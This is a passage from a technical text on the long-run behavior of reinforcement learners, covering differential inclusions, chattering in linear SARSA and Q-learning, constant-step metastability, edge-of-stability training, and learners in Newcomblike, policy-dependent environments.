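| −0.05 | B | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| −0.02 | B | +0.03 | 0.01 |

B is ahead two thirds of the time and A one third. These shares make the average direction zero: 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2) = 0. Noise makes the order irregular but does not change the long-run shares, because x can stay near zero only if its upward and downward movements balance.

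Engineers call this motion sliding, because a learner with several parameters can move along the boundary while the updates on both sides push it back toward the boundary. Suppose a second parameter v moves at rate 3 − v while B is ahead and at rate −v while A is ahead. On the boundary, its average rate is 2/3 × (3 − v) + 1/3 × (−v) = 2 − v, so v settles at 2. Under B alone, v would settle at 3, and under A alone, at 0.

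If the directions on both sides of a boundary agree, the learner crosses it. If they point away from the boundary, zero can still be among their mixtures, which makes that point a rest point, but an unstable one. A solution that starts there may stay forever or leave on either side at any time, so an inclusion can have many solutions from the same starting point.

### The limit-set theorem for inclusions

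Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin (2005), in *Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions*, extended the limit-set theorem to this setting under mild conditions on h. Each h(θ) must be nonempty, compact and convex, and its elements may grow at most in proportion to 1 + |θ|. The graph of h must also be closed, meaning that when points converge to θ and directions allowed at those points converge, the limiting direction is allowed at θ. If the noise averages out over every fixed window of ODE time, the limit set of a bounded run is again compact, invariant and internally chain transitive.

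Two definitions change because solutions are no longer unique. A set is now invariant if at least one solution through each of its points stays in the set for all past and future time. Each leg of a chain may now follow any solution. In the example, the whole line and both half-lines ending at zero are invariant but unbounded, so zero is the only candidate limit set.

Grönwall's inequality no longer limits the gap between the learner and a given solution, so the proof only shows that the learner stays close to some solution over each late time window. In *Stochastic approximations of differential inclusions*, Teel, Goebel and Sanfelice avoid this comparison by using functions that decrease along every solution outside the chain-recurrent parts. They show directly that the learner's updates lower these functions on average. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*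 (2026) uses the theorem for the slow half of a two-speed learner.

### Regions and landmarks

In 1999, Richard Sutton listed the behavior of SARSA with linear estimates as an open problem. The method seemed to "chatter" near a good policy without settling. SARSA's update target uses the next action the policy draws, while Q-learning's uses the action with the highest estimated value. *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) used differential inclusions to study both methods.

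They divide the space of weights into regions in which the greedy policy is constant. Each region is a cone, since multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which action looks best. Inside the region of a policy a, the ODE is linear:

dθ/dt = bₐ − Aₐθ.

Gopalan and Thoppe call the point where the weights would settle if the learner kept using policy a the landmark of a. If the landmark lies inside a's own region, the set of weights for which the learner uses a, it is an attractor. If it lies outside, the weights move toward it, but the learner changes policy on the way.

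The main theorem assumes Robbins–Monro step sizes, linearly independent features and a positive definite Aₐ for every policy. It also assumes that every state is reachable from every other under each epsilon-greedy policy, and that the learner draws states from the current policy's long-run distribution, as an idealized replay buffer (a store of recent experience) would. Under these assumptions, the weights stay bounded and converge to a connected, internally chain transitive set of the inclusion with probability one. For SARSA, the other assumptions imply that Aₐ is positive definite. For Q-learning, Aₐ may not be positive definite, in which case the theorem covers only the runs that stay bounded.

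### Three runs from one starting point

Gopalan and Thoppe's main example has two states, two actions and two weights, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. The features can represent Q⋆ exactly, at the weights (1, 0). They ran a linear version of the deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a replay buffer and a delayed copy of the weights for computing targets. Three runs started from the same weights, at which the greedy policy was already optimal. One converged to the optimal policy, one to a worse policy, and one kept oscillating between two other policies.

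The inclusion accounts for all three. The table gives each policy's true values without exploration, calculated from the published rewards and transition probabilities.

| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Value of state 1 | Value of state 2 | Role in the inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | First | 2.58 | 1.91 | Attracting landmark |
| Second | Second | 0.39 | −0.55 | Attracting landmark |
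| First | First | −1.34 | −1.52 | One side of a sliding point |
| First | Second | −2.38 | −2.76 | Other side of the sliding point |

So the run that oscillated was switching between the two worst policies. With the same numbers, the sliding point is at weights of about (−1.07, 0.20), where the two estimates for state 2 both equal −1.70. The idealized learner's weights converge to this point, but its greedy action in state 2 keeps switching, and it spends about 89% of its time on the worst policy and 11% on the second worst.

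A fourth rest point lies on another boundary, but the directions nearby lead away from it, and the noise is varied enough to push the learner off. Gopalan and Thoppe do not formally prove that these four points are the only candidates. Starting with the optimal policy did not ensure that the learner would keep it, because early noise could move the weights into another basin.

Another of their examples has only one attractor and no chattering, so every run ends with the same policy, which is the worst of the four. Its values from the two states are −4.36 and −1.86, compared with −0.34 and 0.72 for the best policy.

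This happens because the learner has to fit four values with two weights. At the landmark, the first action in state 1 supplies only about 4% of the data, so errors in its estimated value have little effect on the fit. Its estimate is −4.63, but its true value under the current policy is −2.66. The second action's estimate is −3.78 and its true value is −4.36, so the learner ranks the two actions in the wrong order. It therefore seldom tries the first action, which is better, and collects too little data on it to correct the ranking.

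Gopalan and Thoppe also revisit a SARSA problem that Geoffrey Gordon described in 1996. One action leads to a reward of 2 and the other to a reward of 1, but the states in between share a weight, so the learner gives both actions the same future value. If it explores 10% of the time, its three estimates can all rest at any single value from 1.1 to 1.9. To stay at 1.5, it must take each action half the time, so its greedy choice keeps switching. Gopalan and Thoppe conjecture that every limit set here is a single point. That can't be quite right, because the rest points form a segment, as they can in average-reward Q-learning, and the theorem doesn't rule out slow drift along it.

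### When a jump does no harm

Q-learning avoids these traps when it stores its estimates in a table. Gopalan and Thoppe show that with epsilon-greedy sampling, the mean field still jumps at the boundaries where the greedy policy changes, because each policy visits the table's entries at different rates. But the average update on each side of a boundary shrinks the largest error in the table, and so does every mixture of the two updates, so the only candidate limit set is Q⋆.

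A learner can settle on suboptimal values even when it stores a separate value for each state-action pair in a table. In Monte Carlo learning, the target is the total reward of a whole episode under the current greedy policy, so the target jumps when that policy changes. While the greedy policy stays the same, the estimates move toward that policy's true Q-function. A suboptimal policy is never greedy for its own Q-function, so the learner cannot settle inside the region of Q-values where that policy is greedy, but it can still get stuck on a boundary between regions. Oliviers and Vinnicombe (2026), in *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration*, report stable suboptimal rest points, some on the edge of the optimal policy's region, when the learner updates greedy actions much less often than the others.

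They also prove that these traps disappear if each episode updates only its starting state and action, and the learner picks that first action uniformly at random. This holds even if episodes start in some states far more often than in others. Under these conditions, each change of policy along the mean field is an improvement, and noise cannot keep undoing the improvements forever.

### Conditions for a unique limit

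With linear estimates, one way to remove the jumps is to collect all the data with a fixed policy. The maximum in the Q-learning target has kinks but no jumps, so an ordinary ODE is enough. *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation* (Lim and Lee, 2025) gives a condition under which this ODE has a single rest point that attracts every solution. For each greedy policy, the mean field has the form b + Tθ, where θ is the vector of weights. In every row of T, the diagonal entry must be negative, and its absolute value must exceed the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. Any two solutions then move closer together, because each weight's damping effect on itself is stronger than the combined effect of the other weights.

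Subtracting ηθ from the mean field makes the condition easier to meet. With p weights and no feature larger than 1/√p, any η above 3 is enough. But this term pulls every weight towards zero, so the limit solves a different problem from the original.

A unique limit can still be a poor policy. Consider a one-step problem in which action A pays 1 and action B pays 0.5, and one weight w gives estimates of w for A and 2w for B. If each action supplies half the data, then

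dw/dt = ½(1 − w) + ½ · 2(0.5 − 2w) = 1 − 2.5w.

Every solution converges to w = 0.4. The estimates are then 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B, so the greedy policy picks B, whose reward is half that of A. The condition guarantees that all runs converge to the same limit, but the quality of that limit depends on the features.

Epsilon-greedy data can remove the limit's ordinary rest point even if the condition on T holds. Lim and Lee give an example with one state, γ = 0.99, and two actions with rewards of 0.5 and −0.78, whose values are estimated as 0.45θ and 0.79θ. When θ is positive, the second action has the higher estimate, and its negative rewards push θ down. When θ is negative, the first action does, and its positive rewards push θ up. If the learner takes the lower-ranked action 10% of the time, the direction of θ is −0.53 just above zero and +0.14 just below it. The learner therefore slides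 at θ = 0, ranking the first action higher about 79% of the time. Both estimates settle at zero, although always taking the first action would have a value of 50. An ordinary rest point appears only if the learner takes the lower-ranked action more than about 27% of the time.

More exploration doesn't always help. In a related example, exploring more adds a rest point with the optimal policy, but the mean field leads away from that point, so Q-learning cannot converge to it.

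Other work proves boundedness instead of convergence to a single limit. In *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) study a learner that collects its data with a softmax policy plus some uniform exploration, and they raise the temperature as the weights grow. They show that linear Q-learning then approaches a bounded set at a known rate, without any change to its update rule. The weights may keep moving within that set, and the theorem does not establish how good the resulting policies are.

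### What a flat plot can hide

A sliding learner's policy keeps flipping about as often late in training as it did early on, even though its estimates flatten out as if it had finished learning. Both its distance from the boundary and the distance it moves in one update shrink with the step size, so the number of updates it needs to cross the boundary stays about the same.

A developer who stops the run gets whichever policy the learner has at that moment, as with the constrained learner that switched between a risky and a safe action. In Gopalan and Thoppe's example, a safety test of one saved copy would most likely examine the worst policy, and a copy saved a few updates later could act differently in state 2. Developers can check for such switching by recording the greedy action in each state across many saved copies, and by comparing the top action's lead in estimated value with the size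 of recent updates. If a few updates could erase that lead, the policy may still change, even if the estimates have not visibly moved for a million updates.

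## Learners whose step size never shrinks

Most of the convergence theorems so far assume that the steps shrink to zero, but many developers keep the step size fixed. A fixed step is simple to use, quickly brings the learner close to its target, and lets it keep adapting if the environment changes, but the parameters keep fluctuating instead of converging.

Suppose rewards have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3, and a learner estimates the mean with the update m ← m + α(r − m), where r is the latest reward and α is a fixed step size. Each update multiplies the old error by 1 − α and adds noise with variance 9α². These effects balance when the variance of the estimate is 9α/(2 − α). With α = 0.1, the estimate typically lies within 0.7 of the true mean, and with α = 0.001, within 0.07. Cutting the step size by a factor of 100 makes the fluctuations about a tenth as large, but the effect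 of the initial estimate takes about 100 times as many updates to fade.

### Where the learner spends its time

The estimate settles into a long-run distribution that further updates leave unchanged. Benaïm (1998), in *Recursive algorithms, urn processes and chaining number of chain recurrent sets*, studied how such distributions behave as the step size goes to zero. Over any fixed stretch of ODE time, a learner with small enough steps almost certainly stays close to the ODE's solution, so the ODE must also leave the limiting distribution unchanged. This distribution can put weight only on the Birkhoff center, which consists of the points whose ODE solutions keep returning close to where they started, together with the limits of such points. The Birkhoff center includes all rest points and periodic orbits but can be much smaller than the chain-recurrent set.

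On the circle where every solution moves clockwise, for example, all points are chain recurrent, but the Birkhoff center contains only the top and the bottom. If noise can push the learner off these two points, it keeps going around the circle forever. With a tiny step size, it still spends nearly all its time near them because the drift there is weak.

Unstable rest points also belong to the Birkhoff center, so ruling them out requires a further condition. Benaïm shows that the distribution concentrates on attractors if, roughly, weak noise can move the learner around within each chain-recurrent piece. Benaïm and Hirsch (1999), in *Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with Constant Step Size Whose Average Is Cooperative*, prove a sharper result for ODEs in which raising one parameter never lowers the drift of another, and every parameter affects every other at least indirectly. Under mild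 conditions on the noise, the share of time the learner spends near stable rest points approaches 100% as the step goes to zero, even though such an ODE can also have periodic or chaotic solutions.

### The shape and center of the fluctuations

*Steady-State Convergence of Stochastic Approximation* (Zhang and Xie, 2026) describes the long-run distribution in much more detail for learners whose average update is a contraction, as in tabular Q-learning. Zhang and Xie divide the learner's error by √α and let the step size α go to zero. If the average update is smooth enough at its fixed point, the distribution of the scaled error approaches a normal distribution with mean zero, and the gap between the two shrinks in proportion to √α. Their theorem covers data from a Markov chain and noise whose size depends on the parameters.

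One example is a Q-learner with two states, two actions and γ = 0.9, trained on data from a fixed policy that picks the first action 90% of the time. In runs of 300,000 updates with a step size of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8, the last 5,000 Q-tables form a cloud around Q⋆. Larger steps give a wider cloud, and each cloud's center is slightly off Q⋆. Averaging the tables over the second half of training reduces the error quickly at first, but the error then levels off above zero.

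The size of this bias depends on whether any state has two actions tied for best. Suppose two actions both have a true value of 5, and their estimates fluctuate independently with standard deviation s. Q-learning uses the larger estimate in its targets, and that estimate is 5 + 0.56s on average. Since s is proportional to √α, so is the bias. If one action is clearly better, the other's estimate rarely overtakes it, and Zhang and Xie find that the remaining bias is proportional to α rather than √α.

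Developers can remove most of the bias by running the learner with two step sizes, α and 2α, and combining the averaged tables. Without ties, subtracting the 2α average from twice the α average cancels the leading error. With ties, the weights must be about 3.41 for the α average and −2.41 for the 2α average. In tests on four-state problems with ten million updates per run, the correct weights greatly reduced the error, while the weights for the other case helped little or made it worse. A formula that combines three step sizes worked in both cases.

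Such corrections improve the estimates, but the unaveraged table keeps fluctuating. In the engine problem, the two actions for a worn engine differ in value by only 0.23. Rawat measured an error of 0.17 for a constant step, and a Q-learner with errors of about that size could sometimes rank the wrong action higher, however long it trained.

### Waiting for a rare escape

A contraction's ODE has a single attractor. When a learner's ODE has several, the learner can keep switching between them if its step size is fixed and its noise can push it across the basin boundaries. It may stay near one attractor for an extremely long time before switching, a behavior known as metastability.

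To escape, the learner needs a long run of noise that pushes mostly in one direction. Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell developed the theory of such rare events, and Benaïm and Hirsch use bounds of this kind for learners with fixed steps. The probability that the learner follows a given path is roughly e^(−S/α), where S is the cost of the path. A path that follows the ODE costs nothing. For normally distributed noise with variance σ², the cost of any other path is the integral over time of

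|velocity of the path − mean field|² / (2σ²).

The height V of the noise barrier is the smallest action (a measure of how improbable the required noise is) of any path from the attractor to the edge of its basin, and the average escape time grows like e^(V/α). The step size α appears in the exponent because covering the same stretch of ODE time takes more updates when the steps are smaller. If the step is half as large, the unusual noise has to persist for twice as many updates, which squares its already small probability.

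With one parameter, the most likely way out of an attractor is to move against the drift at the speed at which the ODE would move back. The barrier V is then 2/σ² times the distance to the boundary times the average strength of the drift along the way. For example, suppose σ = 1 and attractors A and B are each at distance 1 from the boundary between them. If the drift averages 0.15 towards A and 0.10 towards B, the barrier is 0.3 for leaving A and 0.2 for leaving B. The table leaves out constant factors, which matter much less than the exponentials when the step is small.

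| Step size | Time to leave A | Time to leave B | Ratio | Long-run share of time near A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 55 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.02 | 3.3 million | 22,000 | 150 | 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 10¹³ | 5 × 10⁸ | 22,000 | 99.995% |

Smaller steps make the long-run distribution favor A more strongly, but the learner also takes much longer to reach that distribution. Suppose a learner starts near B and makes a million updates. With a step of 0.02, the run lasts 20,000 units of ODE time, and the learner has about a 60% chance of leaving B. With a step of 0.01, the run lasts 10,000 units, and the chance drops to about 1 in 50,000. A developer watching the second run would almost certainly see only B, although the long-run distribution puts 99.995% of its weight near A.

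Real barriers can be far higher. When the softmax learner is paired with its own copy and the exploration floor is 0.01, V is about 6 for leaving the worse policy and about 20 for leaving the better one. These figures use the learner's actual noise, which is asymmetric. Even with a step as large as 0.1, escape from the worse policy would take roughly 10²⁶ updates. Lowering the floor raises both barriers, because a learner that tries the other action less often gets fewer of the chance matches it needs to escape.

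### Stochastic stability and the order of limits

A state is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time spent in it does not shrink to zero as the noise or exploration does. Here the step size controls the noise, so A is stochastically stable and B is not. Economists also apply this test to the pricing habits of competing firms.

The state that is hardest to leave is not always the stochastically stable one. Suppose three attractors, A, B and C, lie in a row, so the learner must pass through B to get between A and C. The barriers are 0.3 from A to B, 0.2 from B to A, 0.1 from B to C, and 0.25 from C to B. In the long run, the learner crosses each boundary equally often in both directions. It therefore spends e^(0.1/α) times as long near A as near B, and e^(0.15/α) times as long near C as near B. C is stochastically stable, even though A is harder to leave, because the barrier from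 B to C is so low.

Stochastic stability depends on taking training time to infinity with the step size fixed, and only then taking the step size to zero. Benaïm and Hirsch take the limits in this order, as do Zhang and Xie. The ODE method reverses it. The step size first goes to zero over a fixed stretch of ODE time, so that the learner follows the ODE's solution, and then ODE time goes to infinity. In the two-attractor example, the limit for a learner that starts in B's basin is A if training time goes to infinity first, and B if the step size goes to zero first. Both answers are correct, but they apply to runs of different lengths. If a run is much shorter than e^(V/α), where V is the barrier around the starting basin, that basin is the better predictor of where the learner will be. Stochastic stability becomes relevant only when the run is long enough for many crossings. With a contraction,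 both orders lead to the same fixed point.

Steps that shrink very slowly can also let a learner keep crossing barriers forever. With a step of 1/ln n, the chance of crossing a barrier of height V at update n is roughly n^(−V)/ln n. If V is at most 1, these chances sum to infinity, so the learner would keep moving between A and B.

### When steps are too large for the ODE

The escape estimates assume that the learner follows the ODE closely over short windows. Neural networks often train with steps too large for this to hold, even without noise.

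Gradient descent with step size η on the loss Sx²/2, where S is the curvature, multiplies x by 1 − ηS at each update. The corresponding ODE, gradient flow, brings x smoothly to zero for any positive S. But if S is greater than 2/η, the multiplier is below −1, so x changes sign at every update and grows in magnitude. With η = 0.01, the threshold is S = 200. At S = 210, each update multiplies x by −1.1, and after 50 updates x is over 100 times larger.

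For a network, the relevant curvature is the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical run in which the sharpness rises until it reaches 2/η. The weights then start to oscillate, and the loss briefly goes up. The run does not diverge, because the sharpness falls below 2/η and the oscillations die down. This cycle repeats for the rest of training, with the sharpness hovering around 2/η while the loss falls over the long run. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

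The correction comes from a term that quadratic approximations leave out. If the weights are displaced by x along the sharpest direction, the gradient contains an extra term ½x²∇S, where S is now the sharpness. The oscillation flips the sign of x at each update, but x² stays positive, so this term doesn't cancel over time and pushes the weights towards lower sharpness.

Cohen and colleagues add the average push to gradient flow. When one eigenvalue has reached the threshold, their central flow is

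dw/dt = −η (∇L + ½σ²∇S),

where L is the loss and σ² is the average of x². They choose the value of σ² that holds the sharpness at 2/η. Below the threshold, σ² is zero and the equation is ordinary gradient flow.

*The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) gives an example in which gradient descent and gradient flow behave very differently. The loss is ½(y + x)x² − 0.01(x + y), a narrow valley along x = 0 whose floor slopes gently downhill and whose walls get steeper as y increases. Under gradient flow, y increases forever. Gradient descent with step size η = 0.3 stops advancing near y = 2/0.3 ≈ 6.7 and keeps bouncing between the valley walls. Each update, the slope pushes y up by 0.01η and the oscillation pushes it down by ½x²η, so the two balance when x² averages 0.02.

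Letting the step size go to zero cannot reproduce this behavior, because the threshold 2/η then becomes too large to reach. Berthier instead keeps η fixed and makes the slope along the valley ever smaller relative to the steepness of its walls. The central flow emerges in this limit, although the derivation is formal rather than rigorous.

### How well the corrected equation predicts

Cohen and colleagues ran gradient descent, gradient flow and the central flow from the same weights and measured the distances between them. In one run, they trained a vision transformer to classify a small set of images, using η = 0.01. The sharpness reached 200 after about 2,900 updates, and a second eigenvalue reached 200 after about 3,600. Gradient descent then moved far from gradient flow but stayed close to the central flow. The central flow also predicted the size of the oscillations in each direction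 and the smoothed loss curve. The results were broadly similar across six kinds of network, including convolutional networks and transformers.

The central flow was less accurate with larger steps, after large spikes in training, and in networks with non-smooth components such as ReLU units. It also tended to be less accurate with cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification, than with squared error.

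In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) extended the approach to optimizers with momentum, including Adam, a widely used method that adapts the step for each weight. They trained three kinds of network on 5,000 images. For plain gradient descent, the corrected flows stayed more than ten times closer to the center of the oscillations than gradient flow did. The error rose about tenfold when a second eigenvalue reached the threshold and then about doubled when a third did, but the corrected flows kept their tenfold advantage. With Adam, they also tracked training more closely than the uncorrected equation did.

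### What carries over to reinforcement learning

All of these experiments used supervised learning on a fixed dataset, with every example included in every update, so there was no sampling noise. Cohen and colleagues note that similar dynamics occur when each update uses a random batch, but they leave open whether any deterministic equation describes the average path in that case. A reinforcement learner, by contrast, changes its own data as its policy changes. Policy gradient comes closest to their setting because it follows the gradient of an objective. Q-learning and actor-critic methods generally do not, so they have no single loss whose sharpness the oscillations could regulate.

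The stability threshold carries over. Near a rest point, each update multiplies small deviations by factors of 1 + αλ, where α is the step size and λ ranges over the eigenvalues of the mean field's matrix of derivatives. The deviations shrink only if α is below −2Re(λ)/|λ|² for every λ, where Re(λ) is the real part of λ. Zhang and Xie use the same condition to turn stable linear learners into contractions. If the condition fails, the rest point repels the learner even if it attracts every nearby ODE solution, so the step size can change which end states are possible.

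In the linear actor-critic example, the actor's step must be below 0.5 when the critic is twice as fast as the actor. When the critic is 100 times as fast, the ODE is more strongly stable, but one eigenvalue is −98, so the limit on the actor's step drops to about 0.02.

The learner that adjusts a penalty to limit its risky actions won't settle at its rest point with any fixed step size, however small. The solutions of its ODE are closed loops, so the eigenvalues at the rest point have zero real part and the step-size threshold for stability is zero. If the policy and the penalty both use a step size of 0.1, each of the learner's loops near the rest point is about 7% wider than the last. The policy swings further and further between too much risk and too little until the penalty or the logits reach their limits.

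## Environments that respond to the policy

Most of the learners so far faced rewards and transition probabilities that followed fixed rules. The softmax learner paired with its own copy was an exception, because the reward for each action depended on how often the learner chose it. Such policy-dependent environments can arise wherever people, companies or other programs form expectations about a learner and act on them. The ODE method still applies, but following the mean field may now lower the learner's reward, even if the learner uses a policy gradient.

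### Timid cars

Suppose a company wants to know whether its self-driving car should drive carefully or aggressively, so it lets the car pick a style at random each morning. Other drivers can't tell which style the car has picked, so they treat it the same way every day. Careful driving probably does better, because fewer accidents outweigh the longer trips. The company then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars give way and start cutting them off. Trips take much longer than in the experiment, and some of the safety gain disappears. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives this example and cites reports that people do bully timid self-driving cars.

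Other road users can respond to the car in three ways. A driver who brakes because the car has just pulled out is responding to an action, which an ordinary Markov decision process can describe. Drivers who learn over several months that a model of car drives cautiously are responding to its policy, but after a delay. A program that inspects the car's code and works out its action probabilities can respond to the policy before the car has done anything.

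Bell and colleagues model an environment that responds immediately to the policy. In their Newcomblike decision process, the rewards and transitions depend on the policy π as well as on the state and action. Let q(s, a; π) be the true expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s while π is in force. The usual assumption is continuity: a small change in the policy changes the rewards and transition probabilities only slightly. This holds, for example, if the environment estimates the action probabilities from samples.

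Bell and colleagues allow drivers to respond to the company's policy in any way, because most people probably don't reason rationally about rare disasters such as car crashes. A game theorist might instead assume that the drivers respond optimally.

### Newcomb's problem

The model takes its name from a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, and nothing if it expected two-boxing.

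In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the learner takes only the opaque box with probability p. The predictor knows p and uses its own random draw to fill that box with the same probability. The opaque box is worth 10 when full, and the transparent box is worth 5.

| Action | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Two-box | 15 | 5 | 5 + 10p |

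Two-boxing earns 5 more at every p. A softmax policy gradient learner with logit θ therefore follows

dθ/dt = p(1 − p)(10p − (5 + 10p)) = −5p(1 − p),

which drives p to zero from any start. Q-learning leads to the same policy, because its estimate for two-boxing ends up 5 higher. Yet the average reward is

J(p) = p · 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest at p = 1. A learner that starts at p = 0.99 earns 9.95 per round. After about 22 units of ODE time it has reached p = 0.5 and earns 7.5, and its reward keeps falling towards 5.

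The product rule shows what the update leaves out. Let r₁(p) and r₂(p) be the average rewards of one-boxing and two-boxing. Then

dJ/dp = (r₁ − r₂) + (p r₁′ + (1 − p) r₂′) = −5 + 10 = 5.

The first bracket compares the two actions under the same prediction, and the learner can estimate it from its own samples. The second bracket is the policy's effect on the rewards of both actions. It is zero in an ordinary decision process, and standard update rules omit it. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives the general formula, which adds two terms to the usual policy gradient, one for the change in rewards and one for the change in transition probabilities.

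The car company's experiment has the same flaw, because picking a style at random each morning measures only the first bracketed term. To measure the sum, the company would have to run different policies in separate cities long enough for drivers to learn what to expect.

The result reverses if the predictor foresees the action the learner actually draws. One-boxing then always earns 10 and two-boxing always earns 5, so dθ/dt = 5p(1 − p) and p rises to 1. The average reward is 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p, as before. So the same learner can end up with opposite policies in two environments, even though each policy earns the same average reward in both. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary decision process. If the predictor is right with probability c, the learner one-boxes when 10c exceeds 5 + 10(1 − c), which means c > 0.75.

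A program can avoid the problem by rating whole policies instead of actions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested such a program on a version of Newcomb's problem with payoffs of 10 and 1 and an imperfect predictor that reads the policy. It one-boxed whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeded 0.55, which is the best policy. A value-based learner would two-box at any accuracy, because two-boxing always earns 1 more. But Aryal and colleagues gave their agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the test didn't require it to learn anything.

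### A reputation built from actions

If the environment responds to the policy with a delay, the problem can reduce to an ordinary Markov decision process. Suppose the opaque box is full with probability z, where z is the learner's reputation for one-boxing. After each round, z moves a fraction κ of the way towards 1 if the learner one-boxed, or towards 0 if it two-boxed. This is a Markov decision process if the learner's state includes z.

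One-boxing in the current round earns 5 less than two-boxing, but makes z higher by κ in the next round. This difference in z then shrinks by a factor of 1 − κ per round, so its total discounted value is 10κγ/(1 − γ(1 − κ)), which is more than 5 if κ > (1 − γ)/γ. With γ = 0.9, the reputation has to move by more than 11% per round for one-boxing to be worthwhile. With γ = 0.99, about 1% is enough.

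If the learner's table leaves out z, the update adds the same future value to both actions, so the learner two-boxes no matter how quickly its reputation changes. Whether it learns to protect its reputation depends on what its state includes, how far ahead it looks, and how other people respond.

### Which policies can last

Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it uses is best when the agent follows that policy. Formally, q(s, a; π) must be the highest value available in state s whenever π(a | s) is positive. The term comes from decision theory, where a decision is ratifiable if it still looks best to someone who knows they have made it. In Newcomb's problem, only the policy of always two-boxing is strongly ratifiable.

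Their main theorem is that if a value-based learner's policy converges, the limit is strongly ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. The theorem assumes that the learner becomes greedy, so the probability of choosing an action with a noticeably lower estimate goes to zero, and that its estimates become accurate, converging to q(s, a; π) if the policy converges to π. The proof is short. If an action is worse than the best one by δ under the limiting policy, the estimates eventually differ by at least δ/2, so the learner's probability of choosing that action goes to zero.

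Tabular Q-learning and SARSA meet the accuracy premise in any continuous environment if their step sizes satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions and they try every action in every state infinitely often. If they stop exploring, the only guarantee is that all the actions the limiting policy uses are equally good, and every deterministic policy satisfies this condition. A learner that one-boxes early and never tries two-boxing again can therefore keep the best policy, because it never collects the data that would lead it away from one-boxing.

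Every continuous environment has a strongly ratifiable policy. Fixing the environment's response to a policy π leaves an ordinary decision process. Let B(π) be the set of optimal policies for that process. This set is nonempty and convex. By continuity, if policies πₙ converge to π, and policies chosen from each B(πₙ) also converge, their limit belongs to B(π). Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that some policy π belongs to B(π), which makes it strongly ratifiable.

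Ratifiability only identifies candidates for the policy the learner converges to. In the coordination problem with a copy, one of Bell and colleagues' examples, the ratifiable policies are the three rest points found earlier, at p = 0, 1/3 and 1. The learner does not converge to 1/3, because that point is unstable.

### Learners that cannot settle

The next table compares the best and the ratifiable policies in six one-state problems from Bell and colleagues. The average rewards follow from their published payoffs.

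| Problem | Best policy | Reward | Ratifiable policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Always one-box | 10 | Always two-box | 5 |
| Penalty for imbalance | First action 50.5% of the time | 0.50 | Always the first action | −24 |
| Death in Damascus | Even mix | 5 | Even mix | 5 |
| Asymmetric Death in Damascus | Aleppo 2/3 of the time | 6.67 | Aleppo 2/3 of the time | 6.67 |
| Repellor problem | Even mix of three actions | 2.03 | Even mix of three actions | 2.03 |
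| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | Any single action | 0 | Even mix of three actions | −3 |

In the problem with a penalty for imbalance, both actions lose 100(p − 1/2)², where p is the probability of the first action, and the first action also earns a bonus of 1. The first action earns 1 more than the second at every p, so the learner moves to p = 1, where the penalty is 25.

In the Death in Damascus problem, a person can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he expects to find them. If the learner stays with probability p, staying earns 10(1 − p) on average and fleeing earns 10p. A softmax policy gradient learner converges to p = 1/2, where both actions earn 5 on average.

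An epsilon-greedy learner cannot converge, because its policy never gives the two actions equal probability. Its value estimates move along the boundary where they are equal, so its greedy action keeps switching. Over time it visits both cities equally often by alternating between two nearly deterministic policies, but Death responds to the policy in use at each moment. If the learner takes the lower-ranked action 5% of the time, it earns only 20 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.95 on average, much less than it would by choosing each city with equal probability.

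In the asymmetric version, the agent still receives a reward of 5 if it meets Death in Aleppo. Always fleeing there gives 5, while the best mix of the two cities gives 6.67 on average. Bell and colleagues trained a softmax learner whose temperature at update n was n^(−α), and counted a run as converged if its estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 updates. They ran the learner 20,000 times for each multiple of 0.025 they tried for α, and 510,000 times for each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55. It converged reliably when the temperature fell slowly enough. The curve of success rates has a kink at α = 0.5 that kept appearing in repeated experiments, but Bell and colleagues do not explain it.

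Fast cooling can stop exploration too soon. If one estimate stays ahead by a fixed gap g, the chance of choosing the other action falls like e^(−g·n^α). These chances have a finite sum for every α > 0, so the learner eventually stops trying the other action. It could then go to Aleppo forever while its estimate for Damascus stays at an outdated value below 5.

The Repellor problem shows that slow cooling is not always enough. Each action's reward includes the probability of the next action in a cycle of three. When all three probabilities are above 1/4, each action also earns a bonus that grows with its own probability. At probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the rewards are about 2.05, 1.94 and 1.92. The most common action earns the most, so the learner chooses it even more often. Once any probability falls below 1/4, the bonus disappears and the learner favors the action before the most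 common one in the cycle.

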